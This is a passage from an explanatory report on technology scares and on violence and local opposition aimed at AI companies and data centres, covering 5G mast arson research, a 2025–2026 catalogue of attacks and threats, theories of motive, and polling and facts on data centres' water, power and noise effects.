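| I might do the same | 0.31 |
| Violence in general can be justified | 0.03 |
| I might use violence in general | −0.04 |

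The last two figures are too small to distinguish from zero. So believers' support for violence was mostly support for attacks on what they thought was making people ill, rather than approval of violence in general.

Very few participants wanted to burn anything. Belief averaged 1.93 out of 7, and willingness to join in averaged 1.23, barely above the lowest possible answer. A correlation of 0.31 can therefore come from a small number of people choosing 2 or 3 when nearly everyone else chose 1. Someone who chose 2 still rejected the idea, only a little less firmly than someone who chose 1.

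Jolley and Paterson propose that belief leads to anger, which leads to support for violence, especially in people with paranoid thoughts. Their data support this only slightly. After adjusting for age, gender, education, experience of COVID-19 and a general tendency to believe in conspiracies, they found that each extra point of belief was associated with an extra 0.44 points on the scale for justifying the fires. Anger accounted for only 0.01 of those points, or about 2 per cent of the effect. The link between anger and support for violence was stronger among the most paranoid participants but still very small. One likely reason is that the survey measured general anger, not anger at phone companies or the government. Jolley and Paterson suggest a more specific question for future studies.

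The survey also can't show that the theory caused the attacks. It measured belief and support for violence on the same day, so either could have come first. Someone who already enjoyed seeing masts burn might have adopted the theory as an excuse. Distrust of the government could also have led to both the belief and the support for violence. Nobody knows whether any of the 601 participants ever damaged a mast. To test the theory's effect, researchers could show some people the false claim and others a neutral article, then compare their answers, though they would need to correct the claim afterwards. They could also survey the same people over several months to see whether belief usually came before support for violence.

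Almost none of the people who believed the theory set fire to masts, even if belief did motivate most of the arsonists. If 1 per cent of Britain's 53 million adults had accepted the theory, there would have been nearly 7,000 believers for every mast that burned.

### Visible equipment and invisible causes

In all three cases people could see the equipment but not the current, magnetic field or radio wave they feared, so, like people near a damaged reactor, they depended on what others told them. A pole or mast also gives frightened people something to cut down or burn. In Giovanni Verga's 1881 novel *I Malavoglia*, which Shells and Pebbles discusses, Sicilian villagers blame a drought on the new telegraph wire. One believes the wire sucks up the rain and carries it away, and another wants to throw the poles on the fire.

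The villagers made the common mistake of blaming new equipment for something bad that happened nearby after it arrived. In 2020, maps of 5G coverage looked similar to maps of COVID-19 cases because both followed the population. Phone companies had started with large cities, where the virus also spread early. Comparing places with the same population density but different networks would have been a much better test of a link. The power-line studies made more careful comparisons, but they had a similar problem if heavy wiring was more common in some kinds of neighbourhood.

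Distrust contributed to the fear each time, but was much more justified in some cases than in others. New Yorkers had good reason to distrust the lighting companies, which Van Brunt found guilty of gross negligence. In the 1990s the power companies stood to lose money if their lines caused cancer, so it was sensible to want independent research, and the government paid for some. In Britain, distrust seems to have come before any evidence about masts. Among Jolley and Paterson's participants, belief in the 5G theory correlated with a general belief that secret groups control events (a correlation of 0.51). Someone who starts from that general belief can treat every official denial as more proof of a cover-up.

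The type of evidence is a better guide to whether a danger is real than the strength of the fear. In New York, doctors and electricians could trace a death to a particular wire, explain how the current had reached the victim and prevent further deaths by repairing the insulation. Researchers on power lines had a weak statistical link, no known way for the fields to cause cancer, and results that became less worrying as studies improved. Believers in the 5G theory had only a coincidence of time and place.

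Like the European Environment Agency's histories, these three scares are too selective a sample to show how often fear is mistaken. They also leave out dangerous equipment that people accepted, such as gas lighting. In an interview on Pocket, a historian of electric light describes gas as truly dangerous, yet New Yorkers had lived with it since the 1820s, and in the winter of 1889 many saw it as the safe alternative.

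## Attacks on AI companies and data centres

Attacks on AI companies and data centres have been much rarer than the British mast fires of 2020, and the attackers have given many different reasons. The table lists the main cases up to December 2026.

| Date | Target | Type of act | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Amazon data centre in Virginia | Foiled bomb plot | Guilty plea and ten-year sentence |
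| November 2025 | AI data centre site in Meudon, France | Arson | Anarchist cell claimed responsibility |
| January 2026 | Electricity supply in Berlin | Sabotage | Anarchist network claimed responsibility |
| 6 April 2026 | Home of an Indianapolis councillor | Shooting | No suspect named in a June news report |
| 10 April 2026 | Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters | Alleged firebombing and attempted murder | State and federal charges; not guilty plea in state court |
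| 14 June 2026 | Event at the White House | Alleged murder plot | Five people charged |
| 21 June 2026 | Electrical substation in Mesa, Arizona | Alleged arson | Trial due in March 2027 |

The Virginia plot had nothing to do with AI. Seth Pendley, a Texan who said he had been at the US Capitol during the riot of 6 January 2021, believed that the FBI and the CIA relied on Amazon's servers. He hoped that destroying them would provoke the government into a reaction that turned Americans against it. An undercover FBI agent gave him fake explosives, and he pleaded guilty. Most of what is known about the suspects in the later American cases comes from prosecutors, and a charge is only an allegation.

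### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, early on 10 April 2026. They allege that he then went to the company's headquarters and said he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) states that police found him with a document that called for the killing of AI executives and investors. In it, he allegedly admitted trying to kill Altman and asked others to join him.

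His writings are the strongest evidence of a motive. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) quote court documents in which he warned of "our impending extinction" from AI. The Soufan Center, a research group that tracks political violence, reports in its briefing *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) that his online posts moved from an interest in AI safety to fear of extinction, and then to approval of martyrdom. Commentators disagree about whether public warnings of extinction are partly to blame for the attack.

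Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. He also faces federal charges, which carry up to 20 years in prison for explosives and up to ten for an unregistered weapon. US attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

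His lawyer, however, told the press in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court heard that his diagnosis could make him eligible for a programme that diverts defendants into treatment, though the defence was not seeking that at the time. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

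Both accounts could be true. People with psychosis often take the content of their delusions from ideas around them, so his fear of AI could still be relevant if he were diagnosed with psychosis. But the diagnosis would make his actions weak evidence of what other people who fear extinction are likely to do.

Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun towards the same property. Calling this a second attack on Altman would go further than the police did.

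### Councillors and a plot in Washington

Four days before the firebombing, someone in Indianapolis fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, a councillor who had just supported a data centre in his district, and left a note under his doormat that read "No Data Centers". The Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026) named no suspect when it described the case in June. Local residents had been protesting about the project's effects on the environment and the neighbourhood. The gunman may have had the same worries, but the note gave no reason.

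Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned in May because of death threats over a huge data centre for OpenAI and its partner Oracle. The sender of one message hoped that members of the township board would die of Lyme disease. The board had voted against rezoning farmland for the project, but construction went ahead after a settlement.

Wishing illness on someone is cruel, but it isn't a plan to hurt them. A threat to kill can be a crime even if the person making it never means to carry it out, and it can drive an official from her job as effectively as a real plot. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, report such threats alongside arrests of residents at public meetings. The two should be counted separately, because someone whom police remove for speaking out of turn has disrupted a meeting,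 which is very different from threatening the people who run it.

The alleged White House plot was much more serious, but its connection to data centres is weaker. Prosecutors have charged five people with conspiring to commit murder at a martial-arts event on the South Lawn on 14 June. The investigation began four days earlier, when the mother of a 19-year-old suspect told police that he had stockpiled weapons and joined an online group. According to prosecutors, the group complained about government corruption, the handling of records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and "data centers taking up all the water in communities". The case also involved anger at American support for Israel. The Secret Service said the event was never at risk, although some suspects were still at large.

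The alleged target was a crowd at the White House, and the group's other grievances would explain that choice without any concern about data centres. The case is evidence that complaints about data centres had reached people who were already hostile to the government, but not that those complaints made them hostile. The plot was uncovered through a tip from a suspect's mother, not through police monitoring of AI's critics.

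### An explosion in Arizona

A week after the White House event, an explosion and fire at an electrical substation in Mesa, Arizona, caused nearly $148,000 of damage. Rossmann (2026), in *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*, reports that a grand jury has indicted a 23-year-old man on five felony charges, including arson and burglary. He suffered burns in the explosion and called the emergency services himself. His trial is due to begin on 10 March 2027.

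The substation supplies a nearby data centre, but Rossmann gives no motive, and the location alone is weak evidence of one. People damage electrical equipment for many reasons. In December 2022, two men cut off power to thousands of customers in Washington State so they could burgle a business. The Mesa explosion can't be counted as an attack on AI without evidence of the suspect's motive.

### Sabotage in Europe

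European attackers have often explained themselves in public statements. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026), an analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, describes several recent cases. In November 2025 an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of Equinix's AI campus at Meudon, near Paris. The cell accused the data centre company of working with companies that develop AI surveillance and weapons for the war in Gaza and for border control.

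In January 2026 the Vulkangruppe, a German anarchist network, claimed an attack that left 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses in Berlin without power. It presented the attack as resistance to the fossil fuel industry and to the electricity demands of AI data centres. The network has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011. The best known, in 2024, stopped production at Tesla's factory near Berlin for several days and cost the company several hundred million euros by its own estimate.

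On 7 April 2026, anarchists attacked the building site of a technology centre in Pisa, Italy, and electrical facilities that supply weapons factories around Bourges, France. Their statements condemned the links between technology, research and war. Four days earlier, Italian police had arrested a 26-year-old in Rome on suspicion of preparing acts of terrorism. He allegedly admired Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 in the United States between 1978 and 1996. He ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers and wanted people to return to pre-industrial life.

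A public statement makes a motive easier to identify, but it is also propaganda, in which the writers choose the reasons they think will win sympathy and can leave out others. The Berlin statement presented the attack as protecting the Earth and everyone on it, yet the most obvious victims were tens of thousands of households that lost power in midwinter.

Lawful protest can also take place alongside a campaign of sabotage. In the spring of 2025, anarchist blogs called for attacks on Tesla, which they saw as a symbol of surveillance and of environmental harm disguised as green innovation. People then attacked Tesla dealerships in several European cities. At the same time, a separate movement was protesting openly against the role of Tesla's owner, Elon Musk, in the American government. Counting every incident at a dealership as extremism would have confused these protests with the attacks.

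Later in 2026, actions took place at a Microsoft site in Amsterdam in July and November, and AI offices in Montreal were damaged in September. Damaging an office is a property crime and is weak evidence that anyone intends to hurt the people who work there.

### What the attackers believed

The next table groups the cases by main grievance. It includes the threats in Michigan and the alleged preparations in Rome, and it treats Pisa and Bourges as separate attacks.

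| Main grievance | Cases |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | Altman's home |
| Anger at the government, including over water | White House plot |
| Anger at the government alone | Virginia plot |
| Climate and AI's use of electricity | Berlin |
| Surveillance and war | Meudon, Pisa, Bourges |
| Industrial society as a whole | Rome |
| A local data centre, for reasons unknown | Indianapolis, Michigan |
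| Lost jobs | None |
| Unknown | Mesa |

Only the attack on Altman's home clearly fits the idea of people lashing out at a catastrophic risk they don't understand. The attackers in Meudon, Pisa and Bourges objected to what they believed armies and police were already doing with technology. Such an objection may rest on correct or mistaken facts, but it is mainly political. The complaint about water in the White House case concerned a local shortage, and Pendley saw the data centre as part of a government he hated.

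Even the Altman case is an imperfect example of overreaction. Nobody can say how far Moreno-Gama misjudged the risk of extinction, because experts disagree widely about it. Some people who work at leading AI companies think a catastrophe is the most likely outcome. If the allegations are true, his clearest mistake was about what violence could achieve. If Altman had died, OpenAI would have appointed another chief executive, and its rivals would have carried on. The attack would have been wrong and useless even if his worst fears about AI were correct.

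Surprisingly, job losses do not appear as a motive in the table. The Soufan Center (2025) cites a Gallup finding that 61 per cent of Americans expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, and lists employment among the likely causes of future violence. But only eight of the cases have a clear motive. If job losses were the main motive for one attack in ten, a random set of eight would contain no such attack about 43 per cent of the time (0.9^8). Job losses are therefore unlikely to be behind most of the violence, even though the fear of them is very common, but they could still be behind some of it.

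These attacks also differ from the British mast fires in the mix of beliefs behind them. Correcting one false claim might have prevented some of the mast fires, but no single correction would address one man's fear of extinction, an anarchist's objection to border surveillance and a resident's belief that a data centre will drain the wells.

### Three kinds of grievance

Lubrano's book *Stop the Machines* offers a way to sort these beliefs. He separates grievances against technology into three kinds:

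- **Material** grievances concern lost work, exploitation and growing inequality. The Luddites, English textile workers who feared for their livelihoods, destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months of their campaign in 1811.
- **Ontological** grievances concern what technology does to people's sense of who they are. Someone may feel that machines have taken away their independence or made their life meaningless, as Kaczynski did.
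- **Existential** grievances concern survival. The person believes that technology will destroy humanity, nature or civilisation.

One person can have all three concerns. A translator whose work has gone to an AI system may miss the income, feel that her skill no longer counts, and fear that later systems will escape human control. A government could help with the lost income through unemployment pay or retraining, but neither would make her less afraid of extinction.

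The Altman case is existential, and the alleged plans in Rome seem mainly ontological. The attacks over surveillance and war are harder to classify. Lubrano describes a belief among anarchists that "techno-elites" are using machines to build a totalitarian society. This belief combines a fear of losing freedom with hostility to the state.

He also defines anti-technology extremism more narrowly than opposition to technology. In his account, extremists see technology as one connected system that threatens the planet and humanity, and feel an urgent need to bring it down by force. The Indianapolis shooting doesn't clearly meet this definition, although Lubrano includes it among his examples. A person who fires at a councillor's house over one building may not object to technology in general. The note asked for no data centres, a far smaller demand than ending industrial society.

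### Why blame moves to buildings and officials

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who teaches at the Royal Military College of Canada, tried to explain the choice of targets in an April 2026 study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. His main idea is the "accountability gap", in which an AI system harms someone who then can't find anyone who decided to do it. For example, a system might wrongly reject a woman's claim for disability benefits. The engineers who designed it had never heard of her, the company only sold it, and the official who sent the letter was following its output.

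Research on political violence suggests that people are more likely to act on a grievance when they can blame a particular person or institution. Veilleux-Lepage argues that when AI obscures who is responsible, anger moves to whatever represents the system in public, such as a well-known chief executive or a data centre. The Miami Herald quotes another researcher, Jordyn Abrams, as saying that "attacking a data center means attacking AI as a system."

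He adds a "substitution effect" to explain why the danger may then spread to local officials. As executives gain protection, he expects some attackers to turn to people who are easier to reach. A councillor who votes for a data centre also helps bring the industry into the neighbourhood, and residents who may never meet anyone from OpenAI can watch her vote.

He thinks speed makes all this worse. Courts, regulators and welfare systems take years to adapt, while companies can introduce an AI system in months. People harmed in the meantime may conclude that lawful complaints are pointless. Studies of earlier political violence have often found this belief among those who turned to force.

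Veilleux-Lepage groups the resulting grievances differently from Lubrano. His first group concerns the economy, including lost work and the burdens data centres place on their neighbours. The second concerns the state, which may fail to control AI or may use it for surveillance and war. The third concerns private life, such as the harm a chatbot may do to a vulnerable child. The anarchists' complaints about borders and weapons fit this grouping more clearly than Lubrano's. The fear of extinction belongs in the second group, because people who hold it think governments are too slow or too close to the industry to prevent a disaster.

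Veilleux-Lepage built this theory from historical comparisons and a few recent cases. He did not test it on a representative set of attacks, and he does not claim to predict how many attacks will occur or when. He accepts that hundreds of millions of people share these grievances, and that fewer than a handful had allegedly acted on them when he wrote. In his account, grievances provide the conditions in which a few people may become violent, but they don't explain why only those few do.

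The American cases support parts of the theory. In Saline Township, the board voted against the project but construction went ahead anyway, which could easily have convinced residents that local politics was useless. An official whose board had opposed the project then received the threats, while the companies that wanted it were out of reach.

The Indianapolis case fits the theory less well. Approval of a data centre has no accountability gap, because a named councillor backs it in public. If the gunman was angry about the data centre itself, he blamed someone who had supported it and did not shift blame from a hidden system to a visible substitute. The theory applies only if he was angry about AI more broadly, and it is unclear from the note whether he was.

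The Indianapolis shooting came before the attack on Altman, so security added after that attack can't have diverted the gunman. Companies may have started to protect their executives earlier, after the killing of a health insurance executive in New York in December 2024. But nothing about the shooting suggests the gunman ever considered attacking an executive.

A proper test would need a list of many data centre disputes, including peaceful ones. Researchers could record how much influence residents had over each decision and compare the number of threats. If Veilleux-Lepage is right, threats should be more common where officials or courts overrode local opinion than where residents could win. In Festus, Missouri, voters replaced every council member who was up for re-election after the council approved a data centre, so residents in at least some places have lawful recourse.

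The theory is also difficult to disprove in its present form. An attack on an executive would fit because executives are visible, an attack on a councillor because councillors are easier to reach, and an attack on a building because it stands for the whole system. To be testable, the theory would have to include the conditions under which each kind of attack should become more common.

### How large the threat is

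In November 2025, the Soufan Center warned that anger about AI "could give rise to a new violent strand of extremism". Six months later, after the two attacks in April, it concluded in a second briefing that the most extreme language online had turned into attacks on people. The Center expected local elections to become an important outlet for peaceful opposition, but also a possible setting for violence against candidates who support data centres.

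These warnings came from social media posts, read partly by hand and partly with software. The briefing described the number of violent comments as small but growing, without giving the number of posts or the share that were violent. The rise could therefore mean that more people want violence, or only that more people are talking about AI, which would increase the number of violent posts even if their share stayed the same.

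The briefing also found that most online threats were about sabotaging data centres, but both attacks it described were on people's homes. The posts showed anger but were a poor guide to the targets of actual attacks. The Counter Extremism Project likewise warns against automatically treating hostile comments as plans, though it thinks dismissing all of them would be a mistake.

*The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), by the research group ISD, counted 74 violent attacks and foiled plots in the United States in 2025, across all kinds of extremism. The table of attacks contains four American cases from 2026, including the White House plot, where data centres were a minor grievance, and the Mesa explosion, where the motive is unknown. Even if all four counted, they would equal only about 5 per cent of ISD's 2025 total. The comparison is rough, because ISD used its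 own rules and covered a different year, and some attacks may have gone unnoticed.

Four cases are also too few to establish a trend. If such events happened independently at an average of four a year, most years would have between one and eight, so the total could double in 2027 without any change in the underlying danger.

Lubrano nevertheless sees an escalation. He expects regular sabotage of property to continue, with occasional attacks on prominent people, and he thinks this kind of violence tends to grow. Attacks on individuals are meant to inspire imitators, and attacks on infrastructure to hasten the collapse of technological society. He also notes that the man accused of attacking Altman had called for "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of the New York killing.

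His own evidence makes the case for steady growth less certain. He states that nobody has a comprehensive database of attacks on technology, because existing databases list such attacks under labels such as "anarchist" or "right-wing". Without one, it is hard to tell whether attacks have increased or are just getting more attention. One of the most violent groups he describes, a Latin American network called Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, became less active after claiming 48 attacks. European figures don't show a steady rise either. Left-wing and anarchist attacks, most of them on property, made up 46 per cent of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26 per cent in 2024 and 36 per cent in 2025, though only some of these were related to technology.

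A longer historical comparison may be more useful than a count of one year's attacks. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), a CSIS analysis, compares the record of anti-AI violence with how earlier terrorist causes emerged. Some causes attract organised groups that recruit and train members. The two April attacks show no sign of such a group, and Lubrano finds that lone individuals and small, separate cells carried out most of the recent attacks. He thinks they choose similar targets more than they coordinate with one another.

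Public approval could matter too, since an attacker who expects admiration may be harder to deter. In a December 2024 Emerson College poll, most American voters called the killing of the insurance executive unacceptable, but 41 per cent of those aged 18 to 29 found it at least somewhat acceptable. Young voters were a small part of the sample, so the true figure could be several points higher or lower. The poll was also about an attack on a health insurer rather than an AI company, and people who excuse a killing in a poll are very rarely willing to commit one.

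Approval of the attack on Altman seems to have been weaker. The Soufan Center found a "limited but notable" number of supportive messages online, far fewer than after the New York killing. However, the share of Americans aged 14 to 29 who told Gallup that AI made them angry rose by nine points in a year to 31 per cent. Gallup didn't ask them whether they approved of violence.

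## Whether opposition to data centres rests on misunderstanding

Most Americans oppose building AI data centres near their homes, and in November 2026 voters in dozens of communities approved limits or bans. Some opponents have the facts wrong, especially about the share of the country's water that data centres use. Many other complaints are accurate locally, even when the national figures are small.

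### How opinion changed

When Gallup first asked about the subject in March 2026, 71 per cent of respondents opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" (Jones, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 2026). Another survey at almost the same time found only 49 per cent opposed (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026).

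Most of the gap between the Annenberg and Gallup results probably arises because only Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data centre. Among people who took a side, 70 per cent were opposed in Annenberg's survey and 72 per cent in Gallup's.

When Annenberg asked again in the summer, opposition had risen by 12 points and support had fallen from 21 to 14 per cent. This is the best evidence that many people changed their minds, because the same pollster repeated the same question. Opinion had been evenly balanced as recently as November 2025, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), a Harvard analysis of a YouGov survey. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) cites a Heatmap Pro poll in which strong support fell from 13 to 4 per cent in a year.

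Some pollsters asked about national policy instead. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which most Democrats and most Republicans wanted to limit the number of new data centres. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that about two-thirds opposed new ones anywhere in the country and even more opposed them in their own communities.

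| Poll | Dates | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, for the Salata Institute | November 2025 | 1,000 | Average of 0.51 on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | US adults | 49% oppose new data centres in their area |
| Gallup | 2–18 March 2026 | 1,000 | 71% oppose an AI data centre in their area |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 | 61% oppose new data centres in their area |
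| AP-NORC | 6–24 July 2026 | 3,424 | About 60% support limiting the number of new data centres |
| Heatmap Pro | Mid-August 2026 | 2,045 registered voters | 75% oppose one near their community |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | October 2026 | US adults | About two-thirds oppose new data centres in the United States |

### The reasons people give

In April Gallup asked people to explain their views on data centres in their own words. AI Nexus Daily's *Americans do not want AI data centers in their backyards* (2026) puts the sample at 2,054 adults. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centres use, with 18 per cent naming water and 18 per cent naming energy. Sixteen per cent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth worried about traffic, crowding or the loss of land, and a similar share worried about utility bills and other costs. Most of the remaining opponents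 objected to AI itself.

Respondents to the YouGov survey said how they expected a large data centre to affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, economic growth and quality of life. Those who expected it to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support it than those who expected it to raise them. This gap shrank by about half once the researchers controlled for the other beliefs. Expected quality of life then had a link to support nearly three times as strong as that of any other belief. This is unsurprising, because saying that a data centre would make the town a worse place to live is close to saying that one opposes it.

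The Washington Examiner's *Panic! At the Data Center*, an opinion article, claims that hostility to data centres "mostly rests on misinformation and social panic". Its main evidence is a Gallup finding that 71 per cent of Americans oppose a local data centre, while 53 per cent oppose a local nuclear plant. That comparison doesn't show panic, because people may have sensible reasons to prefer the nuclear plant, which does its neighbours very little harm in an ordinary year and employs hundreds of people.

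The article's other example, Loudoun County in northern Virginia, is better. The county has had many data centres for decades and is one of the richest in the country. This shows that a place can prosper with them, though the older buildings used far less power than the largest AI campuses now planned.

### Water

The argument that opponents misunderstand data centres is strongest on the national water supply. American data centres consumed an estimated 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, three times as much as in 2014 (Fortune, 2026). That is about 64 billion litres, or half a litre a day per American, compared with the roughly 300 litres a day each American uses at home. Power plants also consume water to generate electricity for data centres. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has put this at about 12 times the direct use, which would bring the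 total to about seven litres a day per person.

A student in Cincinnati told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that AI data centres were taking water away from farmers. American farms withdraw about 118 billion gallons a day for irrigation, which means they withdraw more in four hours than data centres directly consumed in all of 2023. Published errors have made the fear worse. Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* stated that a data centre planned in Chile might use more than 1,000 times as much water as a town of 88,000 people. The writer Andy Masley noticed that a unit error had made the figure about 1,000 times too large, and Hao corrected it.

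Data centres draw on local water supplies, so their share of national water use doesn't show how they affect a particular town. Suppose a data centre that uses 2 million litres a day opens beside a town of 10,000 people. At 300 litres each, the residents use 3 million litres a day at home, so the data centre adds two-thirds to that demand. If the town's wells or treatment works can't supply 5 million litres a day, someone has to pay for new ones or go short in a drought. In a city of a million people, the same data centre would use less than 1 per cent of what residents use at home.

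By 2021 Google's data centres were using more than a quarter of the water in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, and the city had gone to court to keep the figures secret. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that data centres' water use is "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive".

A data centre's water use also depends on how it is cooled. Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water. Others circulate the same water in a closed loop and remove the heat with fans or chillers, which uses less water but more electricity. A dry town can therefore insist on a closed loop, and a resident's objection to evaporative cooling there does not rest on a misunderstanding.

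### Electricity bills and the grid

Two-thirds of the people in the YouGov survey thought that a data centre would raise electricity prices. Whether they were right depends on where they live. A grid has large fixed costs, such as power lines, and a big new customer can lower everyone's bills by paying a share of those costs. In 2025 economists at the Berkeley laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found that states where demand had grown fastest since 2019 generally had smaller price rises. But once a grid runs out of spare capacity, a new customer requires new power plants and lines, and utilities often spread that expense over all their customers.

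Prices rose this way on PJM, the grid that serves 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. Its independent monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to these payments for the year from June 2025. Spread evenly over the roughly 800 billion kilowatt-hours that PJM's customers use each year, this would add about 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $10 to the monthly bill of a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours. People in those states who blamed data centres for part of their higher bills were right, although fuel prices and repairs to old lines also contributed.

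The figures for future demand are much less certain. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the Texas grid operator was tracking requests from more than 1,800 projects for 474 gigawatts of power, over five times the state's record demand. Developers often apply for several sites and build on one, so most of those projects will never be built. But even if Texas connected only a tenth of the requested power, the new demand would equal more than half the record.

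Data centres used about 4.4 per cent of national electricity, according to Fortune, up from 1.9 per cent in 2018. The Berkeley laboratory estimates that the share could reach 11.8 per cent by 2030. As with water, the local share can be far higher. A data centre proposed in Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, would have used three times as much electricity as the rest of the city, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation.

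### Noise and dirty air

Noise from data centres harms only people nearby. Cooling fans run day and night, and diesel generators are loud when operators test them. In open air, sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A hum of 60 decibels at 100 metres, as loud as conversation, therefore falls to about 42 at 800 metres, which is closer to a quiet room. The nearest home to the Monterey Park site was less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) away. Residents of Chandler, Arizona, complained for years about the hum from a data centre, and in 2022 the city adopted noise rules for such buildings. Someone several kilometres away has little to fear from noise, but walls and quieter fans can greatly reduce it for the people next door.

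A data centre can cause air pollution at its own site or at a distant power plant. Backup generators give off harmful fumes but usually run for only a few hours a year. Gas turbines that run all day are a more serious problem. Elon Musk's company xAI installed dozens of them at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and ran many before it had an air permit, saying that temporary equipment did not need one. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines. If a data centre's demand for electricity keeps an old coal plant open, the people who breathe the smoke may live in another state and never know why the plant is still running.

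Fortune cites a Cornell study which estimates that the growth of AI could release 24 to 44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2030, less than 1 per cent of current American emissions. In the AP-NORC poll, 53 per cent of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with about three in ten for meat production or air travel. American livestock release several times as much greenhouse gas as data centres do, so it is hard to justify greater concern about AI on the basis of present harm. But people may reasonably worry more about a fast-growing source, since data centres are easier to regulate before they are built.

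### Jobs and tax

Supporters have misunderstandings too. In Gallup's April survey, 55 per cent of those who favoured a local data centre mentioned jobs, and nearly two-thirds of the YouGov sample expected long-term jobs. Data centres create many jobs during construction but few afterwards. CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* gives the governor's figures for a project at a closed paper mill in Maine, which would have needed more than 800 construction workers and 100 permanent staff. It would have cost $550 million, or $5.5 million for each permanent job.

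Tax revenue is a stronger argument for data centres. Expensive computers can bring in a lot of property tax without adding children to the local schools, and Loudoun County gets a large share of its revenue this way. But states often give some of this gain away. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research projecting that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost nearly $3.3 billion. A town can therefore gain money while the state loses it, or the reverse, and residents can't judge the deal if officials have signed agreements to keep its terms secret.

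### Moratoria and blocked projects

State legislatures have found it hard to enact moratoriums, which temporarily halt building or permits. At least 14 states considered one in 2026, but only the legislatures of Maine, Vermont and New York passed a bill. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) gives the terms of Maine's bill. The state's governor, Janet Mills, accepted the case for a moratorium in principle but vetoed the bill because it made no exception for the paper mill project. Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, vetoed his state's bill because he thought existing rules were enough. ION Analytics (2026) reports that attempts to override both vetoes failed.

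On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing discretionary permits to data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The halt lasts until officials finish a study of the industry's effects, which Hochul expected to take about a year. It exempts data centres used mainly for medical care, education, manufacturing or certain research, as well as projects whose applications were already complete, and it does not affect local permits. The legislature's own bill set the threshold at 20 megawatts, and Hochul had not signed it by August.

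Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to connect to the grid, and none could go ahead until the audit was finished (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). Pennsylvania set conditions instead. An order signed there in August makes developers pay for their own energy infrastructure and get local approval before the state issues permits, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026).

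Local governments have acted more often. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists several that adopted a moratorium before anyone had proposed a data centre in their area. S&P Global describes a halt in Montgomery County, Maryland, and Fox Business reports that Monterey Park, California, voted to ban data centres permanently (*California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*).

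| Place | Scope | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Over 20 megawatts | To November 2027 | Governor's veto, 24 April |
| New York | 50 megawatts or more | About a year, with no fixed end | Governor's order, 14 July |
| Texas | Data centres seeking a grid connection | Until the audit ends | Governor's order, 3 August |
| Monterey Park, California | All data centres | Permanent unless voters reverse it | 88% of voters in favour |
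| Independence County, Arkansas | Data centres | Through 2031 | Adopted 10 August |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | New construction | 18 months | Adopted 30 June |
| Montgomery County, Maryland | 25 megawatts or more | 18 months | Adopted unanimously |
| Superior, Wisconsin | Data centres | One year | Adopted 16 June |
| Harpersville, Alabama | Data centres | Six months | Adopted 3 August |

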